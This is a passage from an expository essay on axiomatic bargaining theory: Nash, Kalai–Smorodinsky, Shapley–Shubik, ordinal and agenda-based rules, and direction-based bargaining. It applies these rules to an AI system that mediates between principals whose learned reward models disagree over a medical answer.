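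Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, requires that a party not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other parties' best feasible gains stay the same. Only their solution satisfies this axiom and Nash's first three. The proof uses units in which disagreement is (0, 0) and each party's best gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome gives both parties the same utility. It starts with a smaller problem whose only options are that outcome, disagreement, (1, 0), (0, 1) and gambles among them. This problem is symmetric, so any solution satisfying the axioms picks the equal outcome. Restoring the missing options changes neither party's best gain, so by monotonicity neither can end up worse off. Because the equal outcome is Pareto optimal in the full problem, neither can end up better off without the other losing, so the solution stays the same.

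These axioms apply to sets of utilities rather than to the responses that produce them. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, De Clippel (2009) restates Nash's axioms in terms of outcomes and lotteries. Recovering the uniqueness result then requires one more axiom, that preferences over infeasible options must not affect the solution.

### Curvature as bargaining power

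Replacing the clinic's cost x² by x⁴ squares the cost, and squaring is a monotone transformation on the interval from 0 to 1. The clinic still prefers less detail to more, its favourite option is still 0, and its disagreement cost is still 1. (DiBS, the direction-based rule, therefore cannot distinguish the two versions.)

The Nash product is now (1 − x⁴)(2x − x²), which peaks at about x = 0.596. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the condition 1 − x⁴ = 2x − x² reduces to x² = 1 − x, so x is about 0.618. Both solutions are now further from the clinic's favourite. If x² is the clinic's real loss and x⁴ is an artefact of its reward model, its real gain falls from 0.75 to about 0.645 under Nash and 0.618 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

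Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that both solutions move in this direction when agreements involve no risk. If a party is replaced by one that ranks the agreements in the same order but has a more concave utility, the opponent does at least as well. A utility is more concave if its increments shrink faster as outcomes improve. The clinic's new utility is more concave than its old one because its new gain is 2g − g², where g is its old gain, and this function flattens out as g increases.

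The Nash solution depends on the size of a concession as a percentage of a party's gain. At x = 0.5, raising x by 0.01 reduces the clinic's gain by about 1.3% when its loss is x², and by about 0.5% when it is x⁴. The association's gain rises by 1.3% in both cases, so with x⁴ the product of the two gains keeps growing until x reaches 0.596. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, replacing x² with x⁴ makes the clinic seem closer to its best outcome. At x = 0.5 it has 94% of its best gain instead of 75%, while the association still has 75%, so the clinic has to concede more.

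Kıbrıs gives a similar example in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. The country wants a high tariff t. When its utility changes from t to the square root of t, the Nash tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff falls to 0.38.

Economists usually interpret concavity as risk aversion, in which case the result describes something real about negotiation. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, recount a definition of the Nash solution that Ariel Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, which uses only preferences over gambles. An agreement is the Nash solution if, whenever one party would risk a breakdown to get some alternative, the other would run the same risk to keep the agreement. Suppose the parties are at x = 0.5 and the association presses for 0.6, with a 10% risk that talks collapse. The association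 would accept that risk, since 90% of 0.84 is slightly more than 0.75. A clinic with cost x² would hold firm, because 90% of 0.75 is 0.675 and conceding is worth 0.64. With cost x⁴ it would concede, because holding firm is worth 0.844 and conceding 0.870.

It is still strange that risk attitudes affect an agreement that contains no risk. Volij and Winter show that the effect depends on the theory of choice, using Menahem Yaari's alternative to expected utility, in which people weight probabilities unevenly but value each extra dollar equally. Under this theory, the Nash solution splits a sum of money equally between two risk-averse people, however risk-averse each is.

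For learned rewards, the larger problem is that the curvature may not describe anyone's attitude to risk. The clinic's Bradley–Terry rewards r and their exponentials e^r fit the same choices but lead to different agreements. On the r scale, the Nash solution to the ibuprofen question is the summary. On the e^r scale, the clinic's gains over no answer are about 53.6 for the referral, 19.1 for the summary and 1.7 for the full answer. With the association's scores unchanged, the solution is then the referral, the clinic's favourite, so a modelling convention would have given the clinic more bargaining power.

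A principal that could influence its own reward model would have a reason to make it less concave. If the clinic reported a cost of x instead of x², the Nash solution would fall to 0.423 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.382. Both would return to 0.5 if the association responded by reporting a cost of 1 − x, but a principal that labelled honestly would lose out to one that did not. Kıbrıs cites a 1979 result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian that, under the Nash rule, each party's best strategy is to report the least concave version of its preferences, whatever the others do.

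### When more concavity helps

A developer can't rely on the 1981 result to predict the direction of the error, because it holds only under restrictive conditions. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that it requires one party to be more risk-averse over every possible gamble. If the comparison leaves out even a small set of gambles involving the very worst outcomes, the more risk-averse party can do better against every opponent. The Nash solution responds predictably to the curvature of a party's utility between the disagreement outcome and the agreement, but not to curvature among outcomes better than the agreement. This is a problem for reward models because the relevant part of the curve includes outcomes almost as bad as disagreement, which labellers may seldom see.

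The effect of risk aversion can also reverse when the agreement is a gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that may leave a party worse off than having no agreement. A more risk-averse party then needs better terms to accept the risk, and gets them under the Nash solution.

Suppose the assistant can give only the referral or the full answer, choosing between them at random, and each party thinks the other's favourite is worse than no answer. The clinic's utilities are 1 for the referral, 0.25 for no answer and 0 for the full answer. The association's are 1 for the full answer, 0.25 for no answer and 0 for the referral. Both solutions give each response half the time. Taking the square root of the clinic's utilities makes them more concave, which raises its utility for no answer to 0.5 and leaves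 the other two unchanged. Both solutions then give the referral 62.5% of the time. The clinic gains from this change, although it would have lost from the same change when bargaining over levels of detail. A policy that produces responses at random is this kind of gamble, so knowing that a reward model is too concave isn't enough to know whom the error favours.

### The comparison hidden in each solution

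The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, which is the same as maximising the sum of the gains' logarithms. A small change in a gain g changes its logarithm by the change divided by g. So at the Nash solution, no small move raises the sum of the parties' utilities when each is weighted by one over that party's gain. Gupta and colleagues' step-by-step procedure for finding the solution applies this weighting by dividing each party's gradient, the direction and rate of its fastest change in cost, by that party's current gain.

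These weights matter in Nash's 1950 example. Bill and Jack barter small goods, and the solution gives Bill a net gain of 12 and Jack a net gain of 5. Bill gives Jack several goods, including a ball that has a utility of 2 for Bill and only 1 for Jack. If the two scales were comparable, handing over the ball would lower total utility. But the Nash solution weights Bill's utility by 1/12 and Jack's by 1/5, so one unit for Jack counts as much as 2.4 units for Bill, and Bill gives up the ball. Nash notes that the utility functions are arbitrary. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double his gain and halve his weight, leaving the trade unchanged.

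In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Lloyd Shapley builds a general theory from such weights. An outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some scaling factors for the parties' utilities make it both equitable (the parties share the profit fairly) and efficient (total utility is as high as possible). Robert Aumann calls these factors "comparison weights" and lists Nash's solution as an instance of Shapley's. The uniqueness proof above used the same construction, since in its units the solution (1, 1) gives the parties equal gains and the highest possible sum.

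With cost x⁴ and both utilities weighted by 1, the sum of the gains is largest at x = 0.590, where the clinic gains 0.879 and the association 0.832. Equalizing the gains would require moving about 0.024 units of utility from the clinic to the association, which is impossible at that level of detail. If the clinic's utility is instead weighted by 1/0.874 and the association's by 1/0.836, the weighted sum is largest at x = 0.596, where both weighted gains equal 1.

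The comparison is more explicit in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which counts each party's best feasible gain as one unit and then equalises the parties' gains. This resembles scoring every principal from 0 to 1, except that 0 is disagreement instead of the worst response. Hausman's worry about extravagant tastes applies here too. In these units the solution is equitable, but it need not be efficient in Shapley's sense, which requires the largest total gain. At x = 0.618 the two gains total 1.708, slightly below the 1.711 available at x = 0.590.

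Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes a family of rules, due to Joel Sobel, that contains both solutions. Each rule divides each party's gain by that party's best feasible gain and maximises an average of the resulting fractions. The arithmetic mean gives a normalised sum, the geometric mean gives Nash, and putting all the weight on the smallest fraction gives Kalai–Smorodinsky. With cost x⁴, these select 0.590, 0.596 and 0.618 respectively. The rules differ in how much they favour the party with the smaller fraction.

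Some economists reject the usual claim, made in a standard microeconomics textbook, that the Nash solution involves no interpersonal comparison at all. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's critique of that textbook, argues that the solution does compare people, because it equates their ratios of marginal utility to total gain and because replacing one party with another whose utility has a different shape changes everyone's share.

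Much of this dispute is about whether a utility comparison is an input to the rule or an output of it. Nobody has to know whether the clinic at 0.7 is better off than the association at 0.6 to calculate the Nash solution, but the solution then implies an exchange rate between their utilities. In the 1988 printing of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, Shapley describes comparability as a "nonbasic, derivative concept" with an important and sometimes hidden role in bargaining theory. Shapley also argues that cardinal utilities can support such a theory but purely ordinal ones cannot, a limit that depends partly on how many parties there are. The Nash solution therefore doesn't need comparable utilities as an input, but its exchange rate is only as reliable as the gains that determine it, so if x⁴ is an artefact, the rate is too.

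### Stakes that the solutions ignore

Even with correct curvature, one can object that scale invariance discards something important. Volij and Winter imagine two people bargaining over 50 poker chips, each of which gives its owner a 1% chance of winning a dollar. Then the chance doubles to 2% for each chip the second person holds. This changes how much that person can expect to win per chip, not how anyone's preferences are represented as numbers. But the new utilities are an affine transformation of the old ones, so any scale-free solution must divide the chips as before.

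Both solutions would still be 0.5 if too much detail were a mild nuisance to the clinic but too little were a serious danger to the association's patients. Multiplying the association's losses by 100, including its loss from disagreement, changes neither solution. Most people would want to know about the factor of 100 before choosing 0.5.

The defence of the scale-free solutions is that the preference data contain no such factor. A Bradley–Terry reward is measured in units of the labellers' noise, so scores 100 times as large may just mean that the association's labellers were very consistent. On this view, the solutions discard only a number the developer had no reason to believe.

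This is a good reason not to measure the stakes by the size of the rewards, but it doesn't make the stakes equal. A developer may know from other sources that a wrong dose can kill, or that one principal represents a million people and the other forty. In the poker example, too, everyone can see that the chips have changed. Scale invariance prevents even well-established facts like these from influencing the agreement through the size of a party's utilities.

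A bad disagreement point raises a similar problem. INET borrows an example from Amartya Sen in which unemployed workers accept very low wages because the alternative is starvation. Even terrible terms are a large gain over disagreement for them, and the Nash solution doesn't account for the unfairness of the starting point. If the disagreement outcome for an AI system is whatever it already does, a principal it currently serves badly starts from the same kind of position.

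Outside knowledge can still enter openly through weights. Kıbrıs describes a weighted Nash rule that raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight before multiplying, and satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. With the original costs, and weights of 2/3 for the clinic and 1/3 for the association, the solution moves from 0.5 to about 0.40. Rescaling either party's utility still doesn't change the solution, because it only multiplies the product by a constant. The reward models cannot supply the weights, so the developer, or whoever has authority over the developer, has to decide how much each principal should count.

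## What can be decided from orderings alone

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depend on the curvature of each principal's utility, so a developer who trusts only the ordering in each reward model can't rely on them. The developer needs an ordinally invariant rule, which selects the same agreement after any order-preserving transformation of any principal's utility. No acceptable rule of this kind exists for two principals with a continuous range of options, but some exist for three. Two principals can still reach a definite compromise if the developer knows something about the options besides how each principal ranks them.

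### Arrow's theorem and the disagreement point

Arrow's theorem is about rules that rank all the options for a group. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, presents it as a conflict between four conditions, given at least three options and a rule that must cover every possible combination of individual utilities:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
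- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two options.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always settle the ranking.
- Ordinal non-comparability: the ranking stays the same when each person's utility undergoes its own monotone transformation.

A simplified version with two principals shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the rule treats all options alike. When the clinic and the association prefer different responses, their orderings of that pair show only that they disagree, so if the clinic wins this disagreement it must win every other one, which makes it a dictator. Calling every disagreement a tie also fails. For example, the clinic might rank the options, from best to worst, as referral, summary, full answer, while the association ranks them as full answer, referral, summary. The full answer then ties with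 both the referral and the summary, so those two must tie with each other, even though both principals prefer the referral to the summary.

As Sen's extension of the theorem showed, cardinal utilities leave the impossibility standing if nobody can compare them across people. Bargaining escapes it by giving up independence. The Nash solution to the ibuprofen question is the summary when both principals value no answer at 0. If the clinic valued no answer at 2 instead, its gains would shrink to 1 for the summary and 2 for the referral. The products of the two principals' gains would then be 8 and 10, and the referral would come out ahead, although neither principal's utility for either response has changed. (Arrow's independence is not Nash's contraction independence, which the Nash solution satisfies.)

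Allowing interpersonal comparisons and relaxing independence are two ways to escape Arrow's theorem. Baccelli thinks they are less separate than social choice theorists usually present them, because relaxing independence also allows comparisons between people that the condition rules out. The Nash solution is an example, since the principals' gains over disagreement imply an exchange rate between their utilities.

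A disagreement point makes cardinal information usable, but it helps much less when only the ordering is reliable. A monotone transformation can turn any three utilities into any other three in the same order. If both principals prefer both responses to giving no answer, including "no answer" as a third option adds no information about how they disagree. An ordinal rule therefore has to use more of the feasible set than these three options.

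### Does non-comparability require invariance?

These results turn "we can't compare the principals" into "the rule must ignore separate transformations of their utilities". Not everyone accepts that step.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, start from Sen's observation that if everyone's utility numbers double, either everyone has become better off or the unit of measurement has been halved. A change of unit shouldn't affect a rule's choice, but a real change in welfare reasonably might. The usual framework can't distinguish these cases, because its only input is the numbers.

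In Morreau and Weymark's example, option x gives two people 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. The rule picks the larger total unless someone would fall below a minimum acceptable level of 25, in which case it picks whatever is best for the worse-off person. It therefore picks x. If everyone's welfare halves, x gives 20 and 35 while y gives 25 each, so the rule switches to y. If the same reduced welfare is then measured in units half as large, the numbers return to 40 and 70 for x and 50 each for y, but y is still the right choice because the minimum is now 50. Morreau and Weymark therefore require invariance only when the scale, including any threshold on it, changes along with the numbers.

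*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2024) defines rules on levels of well-being themselves rather than on numbers that represent them. Doubling everyone's well-being is then always a real change, so the arbitrariness of units is no longer a reason for invariance. One example rule uses only each person's own ordering. It fixes a level for each person and ranks options by how many people they put above their levels, breaking ties by one person's preferences, then by another's. The rule is not a dictatorship, and it doesn't imply that anyone is better off than anyone else, just as saying that one object is hotter than boiling water and another is heavier than a kilogram doesn't compare heat with weight.

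Suppose the clinic finds the referral and the summary acceptable, and the association finds the summary and the full answer acceptable. Nebel's rule picks the summary, the only response acceptable to both. The rule avoids Arrow's impossibility result because a real change in the clinic's well-being could put the summary below the clinic's fixed level and alter the result.

Nebel also gives the argument for invariance. If two assignments of well-being differ only by a transformation that preserves every relation between levels, perhaps no evidence could show which is correct. A rule that treats them differently would then make the right ranking unknowable. Nebel replies that we have no guarantee that we can know the right ranking, and that we can sometimes judge one outcome better than another before knowing exactly how well off everyone is. Nebel concedes that invariant rules are simpler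 and that some violations of invariance are absurd, such as picking one arbitrary utility function per person and adding them up.

For a developer, the argument from ignorance is stronger than Nebel allows. The developer has to calculate an answer, and if a reward model is right only about the ordering, a rule that uses the differences between its scores is using an artefact. But Nebel's rule suggests a way to reduce the ignorance without comparing principals. The developer can ask each principal which responses are acceptable, which an ordering doesn't show. The disagreement point is a threshold of this sort, and the definition of ordinal invariance in bargaining already transforms it along with the utilities, much as Morreau and Weymark recommend. The definition still assumes that the solution depends only on the feasible utilities and the disagreement point.

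### Why two parties are not enough

Lloyd Shapley proved that, under this assumption, no acceptable ordinal rule exists for two parties. In the earlier example, the level of detail x ranges from 0, the clinic's favourite, to 1, the association's. If only the orderings matter, we can write the clinic's utility as u₁ = 1 − x and the association's as u₂ = x, with disagreement at (0, 0). The efficient agreements are then the points where u₁ + u₂ = 1.

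Now suppose we replace u₁ with u₁² and u₂ with 1 − (1 − u₂)². Both replacements are strictly increasing between 0 and 1. On the frontier, 1 − u₂ equals u₁, so the new utilities are u₁² and 1 − u₁², which also add up to 1.

| Level of detail | Original utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5625, 0.4375) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.0625, 0.9375) |
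| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The frontier is the same line as before, and the disagreement point is still (0, 0), so a solution that depends only on these must pick the same pair of utilities both times. Suppose it picks (0.5, 0.5). That corresponds to a level of detail of 0.5 under the original utilities but about 0.29 under the new ones, because (1 − 0.29)² is about 0.5. Yet neither principal's preferences have changed, so an ordinally invariant rule would have to choose the same level of detail both times.

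The same contradiction rules out every point that the transformation moves. The transformation leaves a party's utility unchanged only at 0 or 1, so four points remain. Safra and Samet list them in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*: the disagreement point, each party's best agreement, and the infeasible point (1, 1), where both parties get their best. An ordinally invariant rule can therefore only result in disagreement, let one party dictate the agreement, or select an infeasible point.

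Relaxing the other requirements doesn't make the rule work. The proof doesn't assume equal treatment of the parties, so giving them different weights doesn't help. Neither does choosing a wasteful compromise below the frontier, because the transformation moves those points too. The result also applies beyond straight-line frontiers, since monotone transformations can straighten any continuous frontier on which one party's gain is always the other's loss.

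### The Shapley–Shubik solution for three parties

With two parties, the orderings single out only the ends of the frontier. If we hold the clinic at its disagreement utility, the most the association can get is 1, and if we then hold the association at 1, the clinic is back at its disagreement utility. With three parties, the frontier is a surface, and repeating the same kind of operation keeps producing new points. Shapley used this to construct an efficient, symmetric and ordinally invariant solution, which economists now call the Shapley–Shubik solution.

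Suppose a health insurer joins as a third principal, all three disagreement utilities are 0, and the efficient agreements are the points where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1.

1. Look for three utilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ such that (0, p₂, p₃), (p₁, 0, p₃) and (p₁, p₂, 0) all lie on the frontier. Each pair of numbers must add up to 1, so all three are 1/2. In effect, each pair of principals makes a deal that leaves the third with its disagreement utility, and each principal does equally well in both of its deals.
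2. The point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is infeasible, because its total is 1.5. Put it in the place of the disagreement point and repeat. Now (1/2, q, q) must lie on the frontier, so q is 1/4.
3. The point (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is feasible but wasteful. Starting from it, 1/4 + 2r must equal 1, so r is 3/8.

The next value is 5/16. Kıbrıs notes that from 3/8 onwards, each value is the average of the previous two. The values alternate above and below 1/3, each half as far from it as the one before, so the solution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

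The construction never uses the size of a difference in utility. Each step depends only on which combinations of utilities lie on the frontier, and monotone transformations don't change which agreements those are. If we square the clinic's utility, the frontier becomes √y₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The clinic's values become the squares of the old ones, 1/4, 1/16 and 9/64, and tend to 1/9. The other principals' values stay the same, and so does the agreement. In principle, a developer could carry out the procedure by asking only about indifference. The first step needs three efficient agreements, one per pair, such that each principal is indifferent between its own two deals and sees the remaining deal as no better or worse than disagreement.

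One consequence is that three parties who divide money, or any other single divisible good, always get a third each, whatever their needs or attitudes to risk. Someone who needs the money to survive gets the same share as each of two people who would barely notice it.

*A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a negotiation with a limited number of rounds, whose outcome approaches the rule's solution as that number grows. Two parties look for a preliminary agreement, and the third can then try to win one of them over with a counter-proposal. On the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, with a single round, the party that makes the first proposal and the party initially left out get 1/2 each, while the party that receives the first proposal gets nothing. With two rounds the shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and with three they are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. More rounds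 bring all three closer to 1/3. The result is unique only under two assumptions about what parties do when they are indifferent. The game never chooses a proposer at random, because ordinal utility doesn't determine how a party values a gamble.

A developer can't fix a two-party negotiation by inventing a third principal, because that principal would need preferences that conflict with the other two's and would then take a share of the agreement.

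### What singles out the solution

Nash's axioms don't carry over to the ordinal case, because no ordinally invariant rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and contraction independence together, as Kıbrıs shows. If the feasible utilities are non-negative and bounded by the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, with disagreement at zero, symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Now suppose the clinic's utility, x₁, is divided by 1.2, and each of the other two principals' utilities u becomes u/0.9 up to u = 0.3 and (u + 0.1)/1.2 above that. These changes preserve every principal's ordering, so an ordinally invariant rule must select the transformed version of the original choice, about (0.28, 0.36, 0.36). But the new feasible set lies inside the old one and still contains (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so contraction independence requires the rule to select that point instead.

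The new feasible set lies inside the old one. It still contains (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because the agreement that used to give utilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) now gives these. Contraction independence therefore keeps (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) as the solution. But ordinal invariance requires the principals to stay with their original agreement, whose utilities are now about (0.278, 0.361, 0.361).

Kıbrıs's remedy is to apply contraction independence only when certain landmarks remain feasible after the contraction. These are the frontier points that the Shapley–Shubik construction passes through, such as (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The Shapley–Shubik solution is the only three-party rule that satisfies this weaker axiom and is ordinally invariant, Pareto optimal and symmetric. A party's best feasible gain describes what it would achieve as a dictator, and Kıbrıs defends the landmarks as a natural extension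 of this idea to coalitions. But the axiom refers to points from the solution's own construction, so it gives little independent reason to prefer that solution. If a contraction must also preserve certain curves joining the landmarks, the axiom applies less often, and other rules satisfy it too.

Kıbrıs's work also shows that the Shapley–Shubik solution compares the parties' utilities. Monotone transformations can bring any three-party problem into a standard form in which each party's best feasible gain is 1 and the landmarks have the same coordinates as on the plane. In that form, the solution gives all parties equal utility, as the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do. It derives the scales for this comparison from the three-way frontier, so nobody has to supply a comparison beforehand.

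With four or more parties, a step of the construction may have several answers, as in a four-party example found by Yves Sprumont. Safra and Samet prove that each step always has at least one answer. When there are several, they combine them by giving each party its smallest utility among the answers if the current point is below the frontier, and its largest if the point is above. Monotone transformations don't affect which of a party's utilities is smallest or largest, so the combined point is still ordinally invariant. The sequence again converges to the frontier. For four parties on the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1, each step has one answer, and the values are 1/3, 2/9, 7/27 and so on, tending to 1/4.

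### Two parties and a finite list of options

Shapley's two-party proof moves agreements along a continuous frontier, which is impossible with a finite list. If a transformation keeps the clinic's three responses in order and maps the set of their utilities to itself, each response must keep its utility. Özgür Kıbrıs and Murat Sertel, and also József Sákovics, have studied two-party ordinal bargaining in settings where this makes a compromise possible.

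One rule is to go down both parties' rankings one place at a time until some option has appeared on both lists. For the ibuprofen question, the clinic lists the referral and then the summary, and the association lists the full answer and then the summary. The rule therefore selects the summary, and any order-preserving transformation of either party's scores would leave that result unchanged. The rule can produce a tie. If the parties rank four options in exactly opposite orders, the two middle options both appear on both lists at the third place.

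The compromise depends on the list of options as well as the rankings. Suppose somebody drafts two more responses, both more detailed than the summary but less detailed than the full answer, and each principal ranks all five by detail. The middle option is now one of the new drafts, so the compromise has moved towards the association although nobody's preferences have changed. A principal that can add options near its own favourite can therefore move the compromise closer to that favourite.

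The number of places between two options in the ranking serves as a substitute for a utility difference, but it depends on which options are listed. If the list contains the levels of detail 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the principals settle on 0.5. If it instead contains the levels whose squares are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, they settle on about 0.71. Listing every possible response would not remove the arbitrariness, because long texts vastly outnumber short ones and the middle of the list would probably fall among the long ones.

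Vidal-Puga mentions an ordinal rule by David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein that uses facts about the options more directly. They define it on the physical environment that produces the frontier, such as the goods the parties could exchange, instead of on the frontier alone.

### Two parties and an agenda

Two parties can also keep a continuous range of options and reach an ordinally invariant agreement if they bargain gradually. In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) consider negotiations in which the feasible set grows over time, as when firms divide their profits every quarter or negotiators in a political conflict discuss territory first and economic questions later. An agenda is the whole family of these feasible sets. At each moment, the latest agreement is the disagreement point for the next stage.

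Let f(x₁, x₂) be the time at which the utilities (x₁, x₂) first become feasible on the frontier, and let f₁ and f₂ be its partial derivatives. So f₁ is the price, in time, of a little more utility for the first party. During a short interval Δt, the extra utilities Δx₁ and Δx₂ must satisfy approximately

f₁Δx₁ + f₂Δx₂ = Δt.

The Nash solution to this small problem maximises Δx₁Δx₂. When two terms have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal, so f₁Δx₁ and f₂Δx₂ are each half of Δt. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer. The most the first party could gain is Δt/f₁, the most the second could gain is Δt/f₂, and giving both the same fraction of these amounts means giving each party half. For n parties, letting the interval shrink to zero yields

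dxᵢ/dt = 1/(n·fᵢ).

At every moment, the parties' gains are in the ratio at which the current frontier lets them exchange utility.

This equation is ordinally invariant even though the solutions it comes from are not. A smooth monotone transformation may bend a utility function a great deal overall, but over a tiny interval it is almost a straight line, so it does little more than change the unit. When u is squared, for instance, a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 becomes a rise of 0.0101, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 becomes one of 0.0021. The unit is different at different points, but a scale-free rule ignores the unit at each step separately. In symbols, if s is the transformation and s′ its slope, the price fᵢ is divided by s′ and the gain 1/(n·fᵢ) is multiplied by s′, exactly as the new utility requires. (The same effect appears when a neural network trains in small steps.)

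O'Neill and colleagues also derive the equation from five axioms:

- The agreement is efficient at every moment.
- Symmetric problems have symmetric agreements.
- The solution is covariant with positive linear transformations of each party's utility.
- Restarting from any interim agreement leads along the same path.
- Agendas that are similar near the current agreement lead to similar directions of movement.

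None of these axioms refers to monotone transformations in general, but a developer who asks only for a scale-free rule and accepts the other axioms also gets ordinal invariance.

Shapley's proof fails here because its transformation preserves the final frontier but not the earlier ones. For example, the agenda u₁ + u₂ = t runs from t = 0 to t = 1. Halfway through, each party could get at most 0.5. After the transformation, the halfway limits are 0.25 for the clinic and 0.75 for the association, so the transformed problem is different from the original. The path ends at (0.5, 0.5) in the original utilities and at (0.25, 0.75) in the new ones, and both points represent the same agreement.

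The agenda therefore provides the missing information, and a different agenda can produce a different result. Suppose that at time t the clinic could get at most t² and the association at most t, with a straight frontier between these extremes. At t = 1 the frontier is again u₁ + u₂ = 1, but the path is now (t²/3, 2t/3), which ends at (1/3, 2/3). The association does better because more is available to it early on, when the exchange rate favours it, and the parties never reopen what they have already settled.

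Only the order of the stages matters, since running the same agenda faster or slower leads to the same agreements. But somebody has to choose that order. If a developer settles the principals' disagreements about medical answers before those about privacy, the final compromise may differ from the one the reverse order would produce. O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given, and mention other work in which the parties also bargain over the agenda.

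Agendas also help explain why three parties can manage without outside information. As the insurer's utility falls, the frontier available to the clinic and the association expands, so the insurer's utility can play the role of time in an agenda between them. Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, treat each party's utility as time in turn and trace paths for the others with a weighted version of the equation above. They then combine the points where the paths meet the frontier and repeat the process from the combined point.

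One choice of weights reproduces the Shapley–Shubik solution for three parties, and other choices yield a continuum of solutions that are also efficient, symmetric and ordinally invariant. So even when the frontier contains enough information to define an ordinal compromise, ordinal invariance doesn't determine which one to choose.

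## Direction-based bargaining

Gupta and colleagues presented the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It gives two parties an ordinally invariant compromise over a continuous range of options. It uses both the parties' orderings and the options' coordinates, which let a mediator measure the direction in which each party prefers to move and how far that party is from its favourite option.

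### The direction oracle

Gupta and colleagues describe each party by a cost ℓ, which is its utility with the sign reversed. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and its length ‖∇ℓ‖ is the rate of that rise. The direction oracle (an oracle, in optimisation, is a source of answers to one kind of question) returns

−∇ℓ(x)/‖∇ℓ(x)‖

at any option x except the party's favourite, where it returns zero.

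Suppose the clinic cares about the level of detail and the length of the warnings. Let a and b be the amounts by which these exceed the clinic's favourite values, and let its loss be a² + 4b². At (1, 1) the gradient is (2, 8), so the oracle returns about (−0.24, −0.97). The clinic would like to shorten the warnings four times as fast as it reduces the detail. This is the best immediate change, but the clinic's favourite point lies in a different direction, along the diagonal.

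If we replace the cost ℓ with g(ℓ), where g is increasing, then by the chain rule the new gradient is g′(ℓ)·∇ℓ, which is the old gradient multiplied by a positive number. Dividing the gradient by its length removes that number. For example, squaring the clinic's cost changes the gradient at (1, 1) to (20, 80), but the direction is still (−0.24, −0.97).

The argument requires g to have a positive slope everywhere, which is a slightly stronger condition than being strictly increasing. The function (ℓ − 5)³ is strictly increasing, but its slope is zero at ℓ = 5, which is the clinic's cost at (1, 1). The transformed gradient is therefore zero at that point, and the oracle's formula becomes 0/0. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, avoid the problem by defining the direction without a cost function. They consider the set of options that the party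 likes at least as much as x. If a ball inside this set and a ball outside it touch at x, the line through their centres gives the direction. This definition uses only the party's ordering, so no increasing transformation can affect it. Where a smooth cost function fits the ordering and has a nonzero gradient, the two definitions agree.

### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

A mediator can work out a party's preferred direction by asking whether it prefers nearby options to the current one, so the party doesn't have to name the direction. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, show that each answer bounds the slope of the party's cost. Suppose the gradient of that cost changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the party says that moving a distance 2Δ/L in some direction would make things worse, the slope in that direction is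 at least −Δ. If it says the move would make things better, the slope is at most Δ. For a small Δ, the answer therefore gives the sign of the slope unless the slope is close to zero.

With two coordinates, the first answer excludes about half of all directions, and each well-chosen question after that halves the remainder. Ten answers narrow the direction down to about a third of a degree. With more coordinates, Scheinberg and Xiong search for directions in which the party is nearly indifferent. In n dimensions, the preferred direction is perpendicular to n − 1 independent directions of this kind. Tao and colleagues' method needs on the order of n·log(1/ε) comparisons for an error of ε, and they prove that no method can improve on that order. That is manageable for 50 stocks, but for a language model with a billion parameters, finding a single direction would take billions of answers.

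The mediator also needs each party's favourite option, and comparisons are enough to find this too. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) gives a method for finding the minimum of a smooth convex function from comparisons.

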